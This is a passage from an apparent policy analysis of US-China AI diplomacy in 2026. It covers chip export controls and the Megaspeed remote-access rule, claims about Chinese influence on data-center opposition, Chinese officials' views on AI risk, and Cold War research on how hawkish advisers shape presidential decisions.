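The evidence on how China behaves when it is behind is mixed. Beijing's old reluctance to negotiate from behind counts against McGuire's argument, but Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the Los Angeles Times that China seemed more willing to discuss an AI agreement as it appeared to fall behind. McGuire also says little about how a larger US lead would affect Washington. In the assurance game, a larger lead would make a mutual race worse for China, so Beijing would need less trust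 to hold back, but it would also make the race more attractive to the United States, which might then see little reason to accept limits on itself.

The hawks' claim that Chinese firms get around the rules is better supported. McGuire lists four routes: buying American chips legally, renting them through the cloud, smuggling them through other countries, and making chips with American equipment. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that a Chinese university with deep ties to the military bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on a US export blacklist. Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center. Blackwell is a more advanced Nvidia line that Trump says China should not have.

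Washington itself opened some of these routes. By May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the transfer of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon links to the Chinese military. Nvidia says its actual shipments were limited and have stopped. Its top lawyer told a House committee that Alibaba and ByteDance had supplied edits to the conditions Commerce planned to place on the sales.

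Lutnick and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argue instead that selling China older chips helps the United States stay ahead by keeping Chinese firms dependent on American technology and slowing the growth of Chinese alternatives. But Beijing has so far turned down large imports of H200 chips, and Chinese companies have rented computing power abroad instead, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times. Those rentals led to the biggest fight over China policy of Trump's second term.

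### Megaspeed and the November rule

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, has reportedly bought more than $4 billion worth of Nvidia chips. It houses them in Southeast Asian data centers and rents out their computing power, including to Chinese firms. American officials suspect it of diverting some of the chips to China. Megaspeed denies this and says inspections by the Commerce Department, Malaysian authorities and Nvidia found no violations, according to the Hindustan Times' *Scott Bessent blames Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department for delay*.

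The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and American agents inspected its sites and interviewed one of its executives, the Chinese businesswoman Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal inquiry, according to a joint statement by the two departments in Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. Commerce did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign companies that generally need a license to receive American technology.

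White House and intelligence officials had been asking for Megaspeed to be blacklisted since the fall of 2025. In May 2026, before Trump's trip to Beijing, Rubio oversaw a classified memo on the company and on Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, whom US intelligence agencies suspected of working for China. China calls the spying accusation groundless. Lutnick still held off because he feared that blacklisting the company would escalate the trade war, according to *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026).

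On November 5, two days after the midterm elections, Bessent asked Lutnick in the White House Situation Room why Megaspeed was not on the list. Rubio, Greer and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sided with Bessent, and the group went to see Trump that afternoon. Lutnick warned the president that controls would start a trade war. Trump called Elon Musk, who supported the controls, and then told the officials to go ahead. Outside the Oval Office, Lutnick offered to develop some options and come back.

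*Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) relies on six unnamed sources for this account, which leans toward the officials who wanted action. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick. The same sources said that Trump had already approved action in May and August, and that nothing had happened either time.

On November 13, Bessent said on television that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the trade representative had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months, but that "Commerce has the pen", according to the Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The White House had expressed complete confidence in Lutnick the day before.

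On Monday, November 16, hours before Trump, Bessent, Rubio and Lutnick left for Asia, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule on remote access to chips. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), is dated November 15 and describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written.

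According to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, the rule requires suppliers to get a license before sending advanced chips to any data center in the world that gives companies headquartered in China access to more than 12 million units of processing performance, roughly the power of 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Chips already installed abroad can fall under the rule if their owner starts renting them to Chinese firms. Exporters also need a license to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a higher risk of diversion, unless the recipient is an American company. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a license.

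The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) identifies a possible weakness in the rule. The bureau had previously advised that export rules did not cover renting computing power, and it had supported a bill to extend its authority, apparently because it thought this was necessary. A company could use both facts to challenge the rule in court.

As he left for Asia that day, Trump said one camp among his advisers wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted "a blowup", according to the Hindustan Times. He said he understood both sides and suggested that Lutnick's delay might have avoided a confrontation. He spoke as if the question were still open, although his government had just issued the rule. Some hawks worried that he would trade the rule away in his meeting with Xi.

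Bessent doesn't fit either of Trump's camps. On November 10 he proposed in a New York speech that the two governments exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Six days later he won the chip rule, and that week he was due to discuss safety protocols and an emergency channel with Vice Premier He Lifeng in Shenzhen. Daniel Remler, the former State Department official who attended the Geneva talks, told the Los Angeles Times that Bessent was showing he valued cooperation on AI risks, but not at the expense of measures he considered necessary for national security. This approach is close to what McGuire recommended.

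China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and promised countermeasures, but it did not cancel the summit. Xi gave Trump an unusual welcome at the airport after the announcement. The two governments can evidently keep talking while one tightens controls, at least when their presidents want to meet. Nobody outside Beijing knows whether Xi would have offered more without the rule.

Bessent also supports pressure only up to a point. *Bessent on AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on November 15 he opposed a bipartisan bill on chips and chipmaking equipment, saying that the existing rules only needed enforcing. Five days later he said that the proper restrictions were in place. He is more hawkish than Lutnick, but many members of Congress want to go further.

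The hawks' victory was incomplete. The Commerce Department has since blacklisted Megaspeed, but about a week after the rule came out, Trump led a push to restore Jensen Huang as head of Nvidia. The Straits Times' *US to tighten controls if chips reached China* reports that Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican who calls himself a China hawk, described the pressure to reinstate Huang as a national security risk.

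### How hawks influence policy

Control over drafting mattered most in the Megaspeed dispute. Because his department had to write the policy, Lutnick could block it for months even though most of his colleagues supported it. The hawks got around him by writing the rule themselves. Someone with access to the president can quickly undo such work. US officials told the Journal that Rubio and Bessent believed in 2025 that Trump agreed with the chip restrictions they were designing, but that the White House dropped their plans after Jensen Huang called Trump to recommend H200 sales.

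Hawks can use intelligence to bring a subject to the attention of the president or the public. Rubio's memo on Megaspeed went privately to Trump and other officials. The FBI and the National Security Agency made their September accusation about distillation publicly, which also put pressure on Beijing. Neither the memo nor the accusation guaranteed a decision. The memo circulated for six months before the rule appeared, and it took a public scandal to break the deadlock. Rush Doshi, who directed China policy on Biden's National Security Council, attributes the rule to the controversy over Jensen Huang.

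Congress can publish what an administration would prefer to keep quiet, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee did with the figures on chip approvals on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. It can also legislate, and the House passed a bill on remote access in January 2026, ten months before the administration acted. Lawmakers are now trying to attach measures to the annual defense bill that would restrict exports of AI chips to adversaries, press the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking equipment, and require efforts to track where chips go. The White House has signaled that it will support some of them. Lutnick is due before the Senate Banking Committee on December 17, and Republicans there have promised to scrutinize him closely.

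Personnel changes have hurt the hawks as well as helped them. In April 2025 Trump dismissed several National Security Council officials after Laura Loomer, a far-right activist, questioned their loyalty to him. One was David Feith, who oversaw technology policy and had long favored a hard line on China. The following month Trump removed Mike Waltz, his national security adviser and another China hawk, and Rubio took over the job. The White House also put more than a hundred council staff on leave that month. The council lost expertise but did not become dovish. Much of its staff supported broader chip limits in 2026, and the council helped write the November rule.

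Summits affect the timing of these actions. The memo reached Trump just before he went to Beijing in May, the distillation accusation came about two weeks before Xi's arrival in September, and the remote-access rule took effect on November 19, the day the two presidents met in Shenzhen. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the effective date. There were so many meetings in 2026 that almost any measure would have fallen near one, and the hawks had wanted the chip controls much earlier, but a Chinese official could easily read the sequence as a plan to spoil diplomacy. Summits also give the hawks' opponents a reason to delay. As Trump explained on November 16, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there."

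### Is China stirring up opposition to data centers?

Since May 2026, many Republicans have claimed that China is behind local opposition to American data centers, which house the chips that train and run AI models. House Speaker Mike Johnson called the opposition a "Chinese psyop". Interior Secretary Doug Burgum blamed propaganda directed from abroad. Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee cited "strong evidence" that campaigns linked to China were partly responsible (Scott 2026, *House Republicans Claim China Is Funding Grassroots Opposition To U.S. Data Centers*). Trump said in August that China "could not be happier" with the movement.

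Senator Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Justice Department in June to investigate. He focused on nonprofits funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai, and alleged that the Chinese government ultimately funded the network. Singham has denied taking instructions from any government, and Cotton acknowledged that prosecutors had not charged anyone in the network with acting as an unregistered foreign agent.

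Cotton's letter also described Tsinghua University as central to China's effort to turn civilian research to military use. The Washington Times (2026) connected this claim with a public panel on AI's dangers that Senator Bernie Sanders hosted in April. The panel included Xue Lan, the Tsinghua professor who heads the Chinese state's expert committee on AI. If American politicians can expect suspicion for appearing with Chinese safety experts, fewer of them will do it.

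Some of the influence operations are real. In June OpenAI banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One had produced comments and images blaming data centers for higher electricity bills. OpenAI thought a private Chinese technology firm had probably run the accounts for provincial government clients, according to *The theory taking the rich by storm* (Brumfiel, 2026). In August *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026) reported that about 200 accounts from a suspected Chinese bot farm had tried to turn Americans against AI. Chinese state media have also criticized American data centers openly.

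There is much less evidence that any of this changed minds. OpenAI did not claim that the operation had shifted public opinion, and some of the posts it found had only three views, according to Key4biz's *Data center, per Trump e Silicon Valley la Cina dietro la proteste*. This deserves some weight because OpenAI needs data centers and would benefit if the opposition turned out to be foreign. Industry groups that blame China admit they cannot say how many posts come from there. Their examples include accounts in Bangladesh, Poland and Africa, and some of the posts repeat accurate news stories, according to Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim*.

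Many of the Republican claims rely on two reports from the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank that studies digital money. Their author, Sam Lyman, used to write speeches for Bessent and has worked for a company that owns large data centers. Lyman concedes that much of the opposition is "indisputably authentic", as Popular Information's *Republicans insist data center opponents are victims of a "Chinese psyop"* (2026) points out.

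*I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (Masley, 2026) cites polls showing that voters were evenly split on having a data center nearby in August 2025, but that 71 percent were opposed and 21 percent in favor by May 2026. Masley, a blogger who writes about AI and the environment, concedes that fringe groups funded by a billionaire aligned with Beijing may have helped block projects in one or two places, but their involvement cannot explain a national swing. A Fox News poll in July found that 60 percent of Republicans and 76 percent of Democrats opposed a local AI data center, according to The Straits Times' *China 'could not be happier'* (2026). Vice President J.D. Vance attributed "probably 99 per cent" of the backlash to higher electricity prices.

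Accusing foreign adversaries of propaganda is useful to people who want to build data centers quickly, whatever they think about chip exports to China. Lutnick, who had resisted chip controls for fear of a trade war, dismissed concern about data centers' water use as "propaganda by our adversaries", according to the Hindustan Times' *Upset About Data Centers?*.

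## Hardliners in Beijing

Officials in Washington leak their quarrels to reporters, as when six unnamed people described the White House argument over Megaspeed. Very little of this kind leaks from Beijing. Chinese officials seldom disagree in public, and they present their own opinions as applications of Xi Jinping's. Le Grand Continent's *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026) points out that when Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote about AI in September 2026, he invoked Xi's thought on making China a cyber power and reused phrases from a speech Xi had given in July.

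Outsiders have to infer officials' positions from each institution's job, the parts of Xi's message it stresses, and the targets state media choose. An official who repeats a hard line may believe it or may only be avoiding political risk. "Hardliner" therefore describes the priorities someone expresses in public, and outsiders cannot tell whether hardliners form a group.

### Who has a say on AI

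The Communist Party created the Central Science and Technology Commission, its senior body for technology, in 2023. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, a trained engineer, leads it and runs a group that directs funding to bottlenecks in semiconductors, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*. The purpose of both jobs is to make China less dependent on foreign technology.

Chen's Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, focuses on foreign subversion, spying and cyberattacks. The foreign ministry talks about equality between states and wants the United Nations to lead on AI. The commerce ministry handles disputes over chips and distillation. In September it threatened to retaliate if Washington penalized Chinese labs for distilling American models, according to the Hindustan Times.

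The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, focuses more on domestic concerns. Developers must register most new public models with the government and pass a series of tests before release. Chan (2026), the Brookings Institution's China specialist, explains that Chinese rules deal mostly with political and social dangers, such as deepfakes of leaders, "wrong" answers about Taiwan, and chatbots that make people dependent on them. That focus has begun to widen. As AI agents spread, the worry has shifted from what systems can say to what they can do, according to research by Concordia AI cited in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*.

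The military's opinion of the AI talks is the hardest to establish. Chen, a civilian, wrote that whoever can use algorithms to perceive, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative on the battlefield. A government that believes this has little reason to limit its own forces first. Experts in both countries expect official talks on military AI to take longer than talks on safety.

Academics and think tanks speak more freely than ministries, but none of them can commit the government to anything. Xue Lan's committee advises the state directly, while others influence the debate through articles and unofficial meetings.

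Wang Yiwei of Renmin University thinks the Party might be ready to set up a "leading group" on AI because so many agencies are involved. The Party uses such committees, often chaired by Xi, to settle issues that involve several ministries. Until it sets one up for AI, American negotiators may hear different priorities from different ministries, even if all of them are sincere.

### The case against accepting limits

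The United States has spent years restricting China's access to chips in the name of national security, and hardliners in Beijing take this as proof of hostile intent. Some Americans now want limits on AI in the name of safety. Limits that both countries accepted today would preserve the American lead in AI, so the hardliners conclude that the safety proposals serve the same purpose as the chip restrictions.

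Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned before the autumn talks that they could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. The Korea Times attributes the same fear to officials, who have watched Washington cite national security to justify blacklists and export controls.

Dario Amodei's September 12 call for a slowdown gave hardliners in Beijing ample grounds for suspicion. Lim (2026) notes in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that Amodei's essay described AI development as a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes. Amodei proposed that AI companies, the United States and other democracies coordinate the slowdown, which would need China's cooperation. He also wanted to cut off China's access to chipmaking equipment, smuggled chips and remote data centers. A Chinese official could reasonably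 see this as a plan to slow China down more than anyone else.

Beijing answered two days later. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, complained of "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state newspaper China Daily called Amodei's suggestion a "self-serving bid for profit" (Trivium China Podcast, *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*). State media also called the suggestion a "Cold War playbook" (Lee, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, 2026). Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms, because China regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability" (The News International, *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?*, 2026).

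President Trump's response seriously weakens this argument. If AI safety were Washington's tool for containing China, he should have welcomed Amodei's plan. Instead, he denounced efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China. Chinese state media and Trump rejected the same proposal in the same month, each saying it would help the other country.

The claim that a lagging country should refuse limits is stronger, because it does not depend on American motives. In the assurance game, a government with enough trust holds back because it values mutual restraint (say, at 4) more than racing alone (at 3). But a government that expects a freeze to make its inferiority permanent might value mutual restraint at only 2.5. It would then race even if it were certain that its rival would stop, so reassurance would not help. This fits China's long reluctance to negotiate in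 areas where it lags. It may also explain why Beijing could accept human control of nuclear weapons in 2024, since that promise did not freeze either country's position in AI.

Suspicion of American rules extends beyond the hardliners. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants the two countries to exchange incident reports and methods for testing models. But she wrote in May that China would not accept "being folded passively" into compliance frameworks that the United States alone had defined, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. She also warned against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange.

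### What Chen Yixin wrote

The regulator's magazine, *China Cyberspace*, released Chen's essay on September 13, a day after Amodei's. The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* found no sign that the timing was coordinated, and Chen's essay did not mention the American calls to slow down. In Cowhig's (2026) translation, Chen opens by calling AI a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers. Chen writes that innovation should be the driving force of China's policy, with security as the "baseline requirement".

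Chen then lists six risks, which the Chinese finance site JRJ (2026) reprinted at length:

1. Hostile forces use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread political rumors, which threatens China's political system and ideology.
2. AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and faster. Chen names two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as marking the change.
3. Foreign intelligence agencies use AI to collect secrets, and careless Chinese users feed sensitive information into foreign AI products.
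4. Countries with an advantage in AI use blacklists, technology controls, industry standards and closed models to hold others back.
5. Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions strain a legal system that cannot keep up.
6. AI changes warfare, as it did in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

The essay centers on the Party's survival, but none of its six risks is an AI system escaping its makers. The fifth comes closest, and it deals with bias, privacy and legal responsibility. The Los Angeles Times nevertheless summarized the essay as a warning that runaway AI capabilities could threaten Party control. The passages about threats to the Party describe people using AI, many of them foreign. This matters for diplomacy because a government afraid of hostile forces armed with AI is likely to suspect the United States, whereas one afraid of runaway AI could see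 it as another potential victim.

Some of Chen's complaints have a factual basis. On September 10, Anthropic had alleged that users from China's armed forces and defense companies had in some cases entered surveillance data and weapons plans into its AI model, Claude. If that is true, Chinese institutions were giving secrets to an American company, which is the sort of leak Chen describes.

The fourth risk is the most revealing for negotiators because Chen counts American technology controls among the dangers of AI, alongside cyberattacks and deepfakes. American delegates in Geneva, by contrast, thought their Chinese counterparts were changing the subject when they brought up export controls. Chen's list also includes closed models, which American labs often defend as a safeguard because nobody can download them and remove their protections.

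Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, reads the essay as a red line drawn before the September talks, telling Chinese companies and foreign competitors that Beijing would never trade political security or control of data for an international safety agreement. 世界新聞網's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治* relays his comments from the New York Times. Chen's conclusion gives this reading some support. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) quotes him as opposing "hegemonism and technological barriers", and his remedies include more research on Chinese chips and software.

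Chen's essay can also be read as cautious. He wanted a platform to supervise AI security, regular public guidance on risks and faster legislation, according to 联合早报's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*. Those measures would help against runaway AI systems as well as foreign spies. He also promised more international cooperation, especially with developing countries, but did not mention talks with the United States. One American official told the Los Angeles Times that the essay accurately reflected private thinking in Xi's government about the growing risks.

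Gao's reading fits the text better, but the essay is weak evidence of a new hard line. An intelligence chief is supposed to worry about foreign enemies, and Chen would probably have listed most of these threats whatever Beijing planned to do in the talks. The American official's remark is a single anonymous judgment and gives no information about which risks Chinese leaders discuss in private.

### Xi's speech and the more cautious voices

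Xi had gone further than Chen on loss of control. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, he said that the faster AI develops, the sooner governments must improve their safeguards against losing control of it. He compared AI to a fine horse that should run fast and steadily. The state news agency Xinhua (2026) quotes him as calling for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control.

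In the same speech, Xi asked countries to oppose stretching the concept of national security in AI and putting one country's security above others'. Anyone in Beijing can therefore quote him to support either caution about AI or resistance to Washington. Guo took both positions within two days. After his rebuke on September 14, he said on the 15th that fast progress made it more important to stop AI "getting out of control", and announced that Chinese authorities had updated their AI safety framework, according to Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026).

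Lower-ranking officials tend to support international cooperation on AI while making clear that China's own interests come first. Zhang Hongshi (2026), who runs the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, wrote in People's Daily on December 1 that countries should share information about AI risks and work together on testing and emergency response. He added that China should take part on condition that it protects its national security and development interests.

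Some Chinese experts give priority to the dangers that both countries face. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February. That month Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (2026) held discussions in Munich with the Brookings Institution and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue. In March the Tsinghua center published a report on how terrorists and criminals could misuse AI, which has been one of Washington's main concerns.

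The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank that foreign analysts have long linked to Chen's ministry, warned in a May essay that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises. It argued that only China and the United States had the resources to lead the world toward a solution. So even people close to the security services do not all describe the problem as Chen does.

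Xue Lan's view that models should not improve themselves continuously without human involvement is more specific than anything in Xi's speech. Chan reports that Chinese companies are also working on self-improvement, but think takeoff is far away because they lack computing power. American labs expect to reach it sooner, so a rule like Xue's would restrict them first. His view could be sincere advice about the most dangerous kind of AI research, a limit that happens to suit China, or both. Washington could find out by asking whether Beijing would let anyone check that Chinese labs follow the same rule.

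### What this does to negotiations

Divided responsibility for AI policy helps explain why Chinese delegates in Geneva kept to scripts, which frustrated the Americans. A delegate whose ministry controls only part of that policy cannot safely improvise about the rest, especially when a remark might contradict Xi. In China, technical expertise and the authority to negotiate also tend to belong to different people or institutions. Beijing has also been reluctant to commit to formal talks until Washington clarifies its goals, a reasonable request given the administration's internal disagreements.

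Which ministry represents China influences the agenda. The foreign ministry spoke for China after Geneva, but distillation and chips are routine topics in the trade talks that took up AI in 2026. Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, has discussed a newer Chinese argument that banning distillation is itself an unfair trading practice.

This complicates the signs that Beijing is dropping its old demand for looser chip controls, such as the government adviser's prediction and Xi's decision to go ahead with the Shenzhen summit despite the new chip rule. With AI on the trade agenda, Chinese negotiators no longer need to make chips a precondition, because they can raise chip controls in the same talks. Chen's fourth risk gives them a security argument for doing so.

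Another conflict concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in May that the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Chinese labs specialize in giving models away. According to the Trivium China Podcast, about 70 percent of the derivative models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, build on Chinese ones. A rule against spreading powerful models would therefore restrict Chinese labs first, just as Xue's rule would restrict American ones, so each government can easily support the limit that mostly applies to the other.

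Schaefer thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's mind about open-weight releases. Based on its behavior over COVID-19, she also expects that Beijing would withhold information about what had happened. That would be a serious problem for the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to open in September. Chinese officials have signaled a willingness to share information about AI accidents, but nobody can test it until China has an accident that it finds embarrassing.

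Chinese AI companies are not very open now. Concordia AI found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety evaluation results alongside any release over the previous year. The monthly number of Chinese papers on the safety of the most advanced AI rose by roughly 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. Disclosure is what would reassure Americans, but it is growing more slowly than research.

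### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In July 2026 China and 28 other countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. It gives Beijing a place to discuss rules without starting from an American draft. China had set out its principles in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which opposed using an advantage in AI to manipulate opinion or interfere in other countries' affairs. Chen's first risk was therefore a longstanding concern of Chinese diplomacy.

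Many developing countries are short of computing power and have their own reasons to resent restrictions on technology. Guo said in September that "no single country or enterprise" could solve the problems of AI, and that the United Nations should play the main role. In a November speech to business leaders in Shenzhen, Xi asked Asia-Pacific economies to coordinate more on AI, according to *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026). In forums like these, China can ask for an equal say in deciding what counts as a threat and expect plenty of support.

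The new organization is a poor substitute for a deal with Washington, though. American labs build the models that Chen named, and rules that the United States ignores would not constrain those models. Hardliners could still use the organization to avoid bilateral limits by insisting that all countries should decide such questions. So far Beijing has pursued both approaches, agreeing to the new dialogue with Washington two months after founding the organization.

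### Does Beijing want talks because it is behind?

Kyle Chan and Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, both attribute Beijing's interest in talks to Chinese weakness. But Chan thinks Beijing is worried about AI itself, while McGuire thinks it is mostly worried about losing and is using the talks to catch up.

CSIS analyst Barath Harithas develops the second idea by imagining how a Chinese planner might think. The weaker side would hide its strengths as well as its weaknesses, perhaps by disguising a large data center's power use as an aluminum smelter's. Washington might discover major advances one or two years late. Harithas estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI processors at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, but argued that China needed only enough in one place for a single lab to keep up.

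The estimate is useful, but the hidden strategy is conjecture. It is also hard to disprove, because it is equally consistent with a Chinese breakthrough and a lack of visible progress.

Beijing's reaction to Amodei's plan is a better test of whether it wants a pause so that it can catch up. If Chinese leaders mainly wanted time, a slowdown by the leading American labs should have appealed to them, and Trump rejected it for that reason. Chinese officials and state media attacked it anyway. This is evidence against the catch-up motive, but it isn't decisive, because the plan came with tighter controls on China and nobody has offered Beijing a slowdown without them.

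Chan's simpler explanation is that Chinese companies want to narrow the gap by moving faster and do not think a crisis is close enough to justify stopping. Before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies suspected that having few or no guardrails would suit both presidents "just fine".

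China gives up little by joining a dialogue that sets no limits. It gains equal status, some warning of American accidents and perhaps technical knowledge. McGuire worries about the last of these. Daniel Remler argues that Chinese leaders would surely dislike an AI that undermined their rule, but that it would be "a huge leap" to conclude that they want an international solution, particularly while they feel they are behind.

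The evidence from 2026 suggests that Beijing wants to talk and to catch up in AI, but it does not show that Beijing sees the talks as the way to catch up. It is not yet known whether Beijing would accept a limit that hurts China. Washington would learn more from an offer to restrict the release of China's most capable open-weight models than from another speech about human control.

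## How much hawkish advisers and leaders change decisions

The officials who pushed for the November chip rule got it, but that does not show that they changed American policy. The rivalry with China might lead any administration to adopt such controls, whoever advised it. Or Trump might have picked advisers who would recommend what he already wanted. To separate these explanations, researchers need to compare many decisions that the same presidents made with different advisers. The best evidence of that kind comes from the Cold War.

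### Cold War presidents and their advisers

In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making* (2024), Jost, Kertzer and colleagues gathered records of 2,685 meetings that US presidents held with their advisers between 1947 and 1988. They split the records into 104,504 remarks by 1,134 people and listed the substantive decisions from each meeting. Of the 950 decisions about adversaries, 702 were conflictual, ranging from verbal threats to the use of force, and 248 were cooperative.

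Jost and colleagues estimated hawkishness from biographies. They trained a machine-learning model on 15 questions from Cold War surveys in which other scholars had asked American foreign policy leaders, for example, whether to contain communism by force. The model learned how answers varied with party, education, birth decade, military service and similar facts. The researchers then used it to score everyone in the meetings from 0 to 1. This method avoids the circular reasoning of calling an adviser a hawk because he recommended force, then using his hawkishness to explain the recommendation.

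Presidents used these meetings to get advice. In a sample of 258 meetings, about a third of the presidents' remarks asked for information or opinions, and participants disagreed in 64 percent of the meetings. An adviser whose hawkishness score was at the 80th percentile was 72 percent more likely to recommend coercion or conflict than one at the 20th.

Meetings with more hawkish advice also had more conflictual decisions. The researchers weighted each adviser's score by how much that person spoke, and estimated 0.14 conflictual decisions per meeting with the most dovish mix of advice in the records and 0.42 with the most hawkish. Few real personnel changes would shift advice that far. Their estimates imply about 35 percent more conflictual decisions for a shift of a tenth of the scale toward hawkishness. The president's own hawkishness made almost no difference (0.26 against 0.28), but eight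 presidents are too few to settle that point.

A president who already wants a confrontation might invite hawks to the meeting, so their presence may not be the cause. To try to account for this, Jost and colleagues compared meetings under the same president and controlled for the subjects on the agenda. They also found that hawkishness varied at least 5.6 times as much within administrations as between them, which is not what one would expect if presidents simply hired people who thought as they did. A separate test used 501 months of data on American involvement in military disputes instead of meetings, and more hawkish senior advisers were still associated with more disputes.

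These checks make it unlikely that advisers only echoed the president, but they cannot rule it out. Advisers were not assigned at random, and a president can turn to hawks in the same month that he changes his own mind. The scores are also crude. In an example from 1954, Vice President Richard Nixon scores 0.42, lower than the treasury secretary's 0.54, although Nixon was already famous for his anti-communism. Of the 950 decisions, 417 were made under Dwight Eisenhower, who ran an unusually formal system, and 22 under Jimmy Carter.

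The records also leave out meetings the president did not attend. A similar study of the Megaspeed dispute would miss most of Lutnick's influence, which came from his department's control over drafting rather than from what he told the president.

It is less clear why hawkish advisers are persuasive. Robert Schub, one of the four researchers, has since presented evidence that they prevail because other people defer to them, especially conservative leaders who admire the traits associated with hawkishness. According to FIU's announcement of his talk, *Advisory Influence in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, neither extra experience nor better social connections made advisers more influential. The 2024 paper, however, found that hawkish and dovish presidents responded to advisers about equally, so the role of a leader's own outlook remains unsettled.

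Leaders can also protect themselves from their advisers. *The Role of Advisors* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2025) points out that leaders design the process through which advice reaches them. Trump keeps rival camps around him and takes calls from outsiders such as Elon Musk and Jensen Huang. That probably makes any one adviser less powerful than in Eisenhower's orderly council, but it makes Trump's decisions depend more on who talks to him last.

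### Whether groups correct hawkish errors

*Why Hawks Win*, a 2007 article, proposes that presidents listen to hawks because of common biases in judgment, not necessarily because hawks are often right. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on errors of judgment, and Jonathan Renshon, then a graduate student in government, listed the biases that psychologists had documented over 40 years and concluded that almost all of them favor conflict over concession. According to Harvard Magazine's summary, these biases lead people to exaggerate an adversary's evil intentions, misjudge how the adversary sees them, expect too much when fighting starts and concede too little in negotiations.

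Some of their evidence came from simulated conflicts. Econlib (2015) quotes their later account of one experiment, in which people from around Cambridge, Massachusetts, ranked themselves against the other players and then played six rounds of a war game. In each round, they chose among options such as negotiating, surrendering and fighting. The experimenters found a link between overconfidence and war.

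The article was controversial, and *Foreign Policy*, which published it, staged a debate between the conservative writer Matthew Continetti and the liberal writer Matthew Yglesias. Kahneman and Renshon acknowledged the controversy in *Hawkish Biases* (2009) and tried to clarify their claim. A tilt toward hawkish choices does not make a particular hawkish choice wrong, and the original article conceded that British doves had misjudged Hitler in the 1930s. Counting biases also does not show how strong each one is. Most of the evidence had no connection with international politics, as the passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Do Biases Favor Hawks?* admits.

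Not all common errors of judgment favor hawks. People often prefer doing nothing to taking a step that might cause harm, which should hold back a leader considering war. This preference helps doves less on AI, because companies will keep building more powerful models, and the race will continue, unless governments act.

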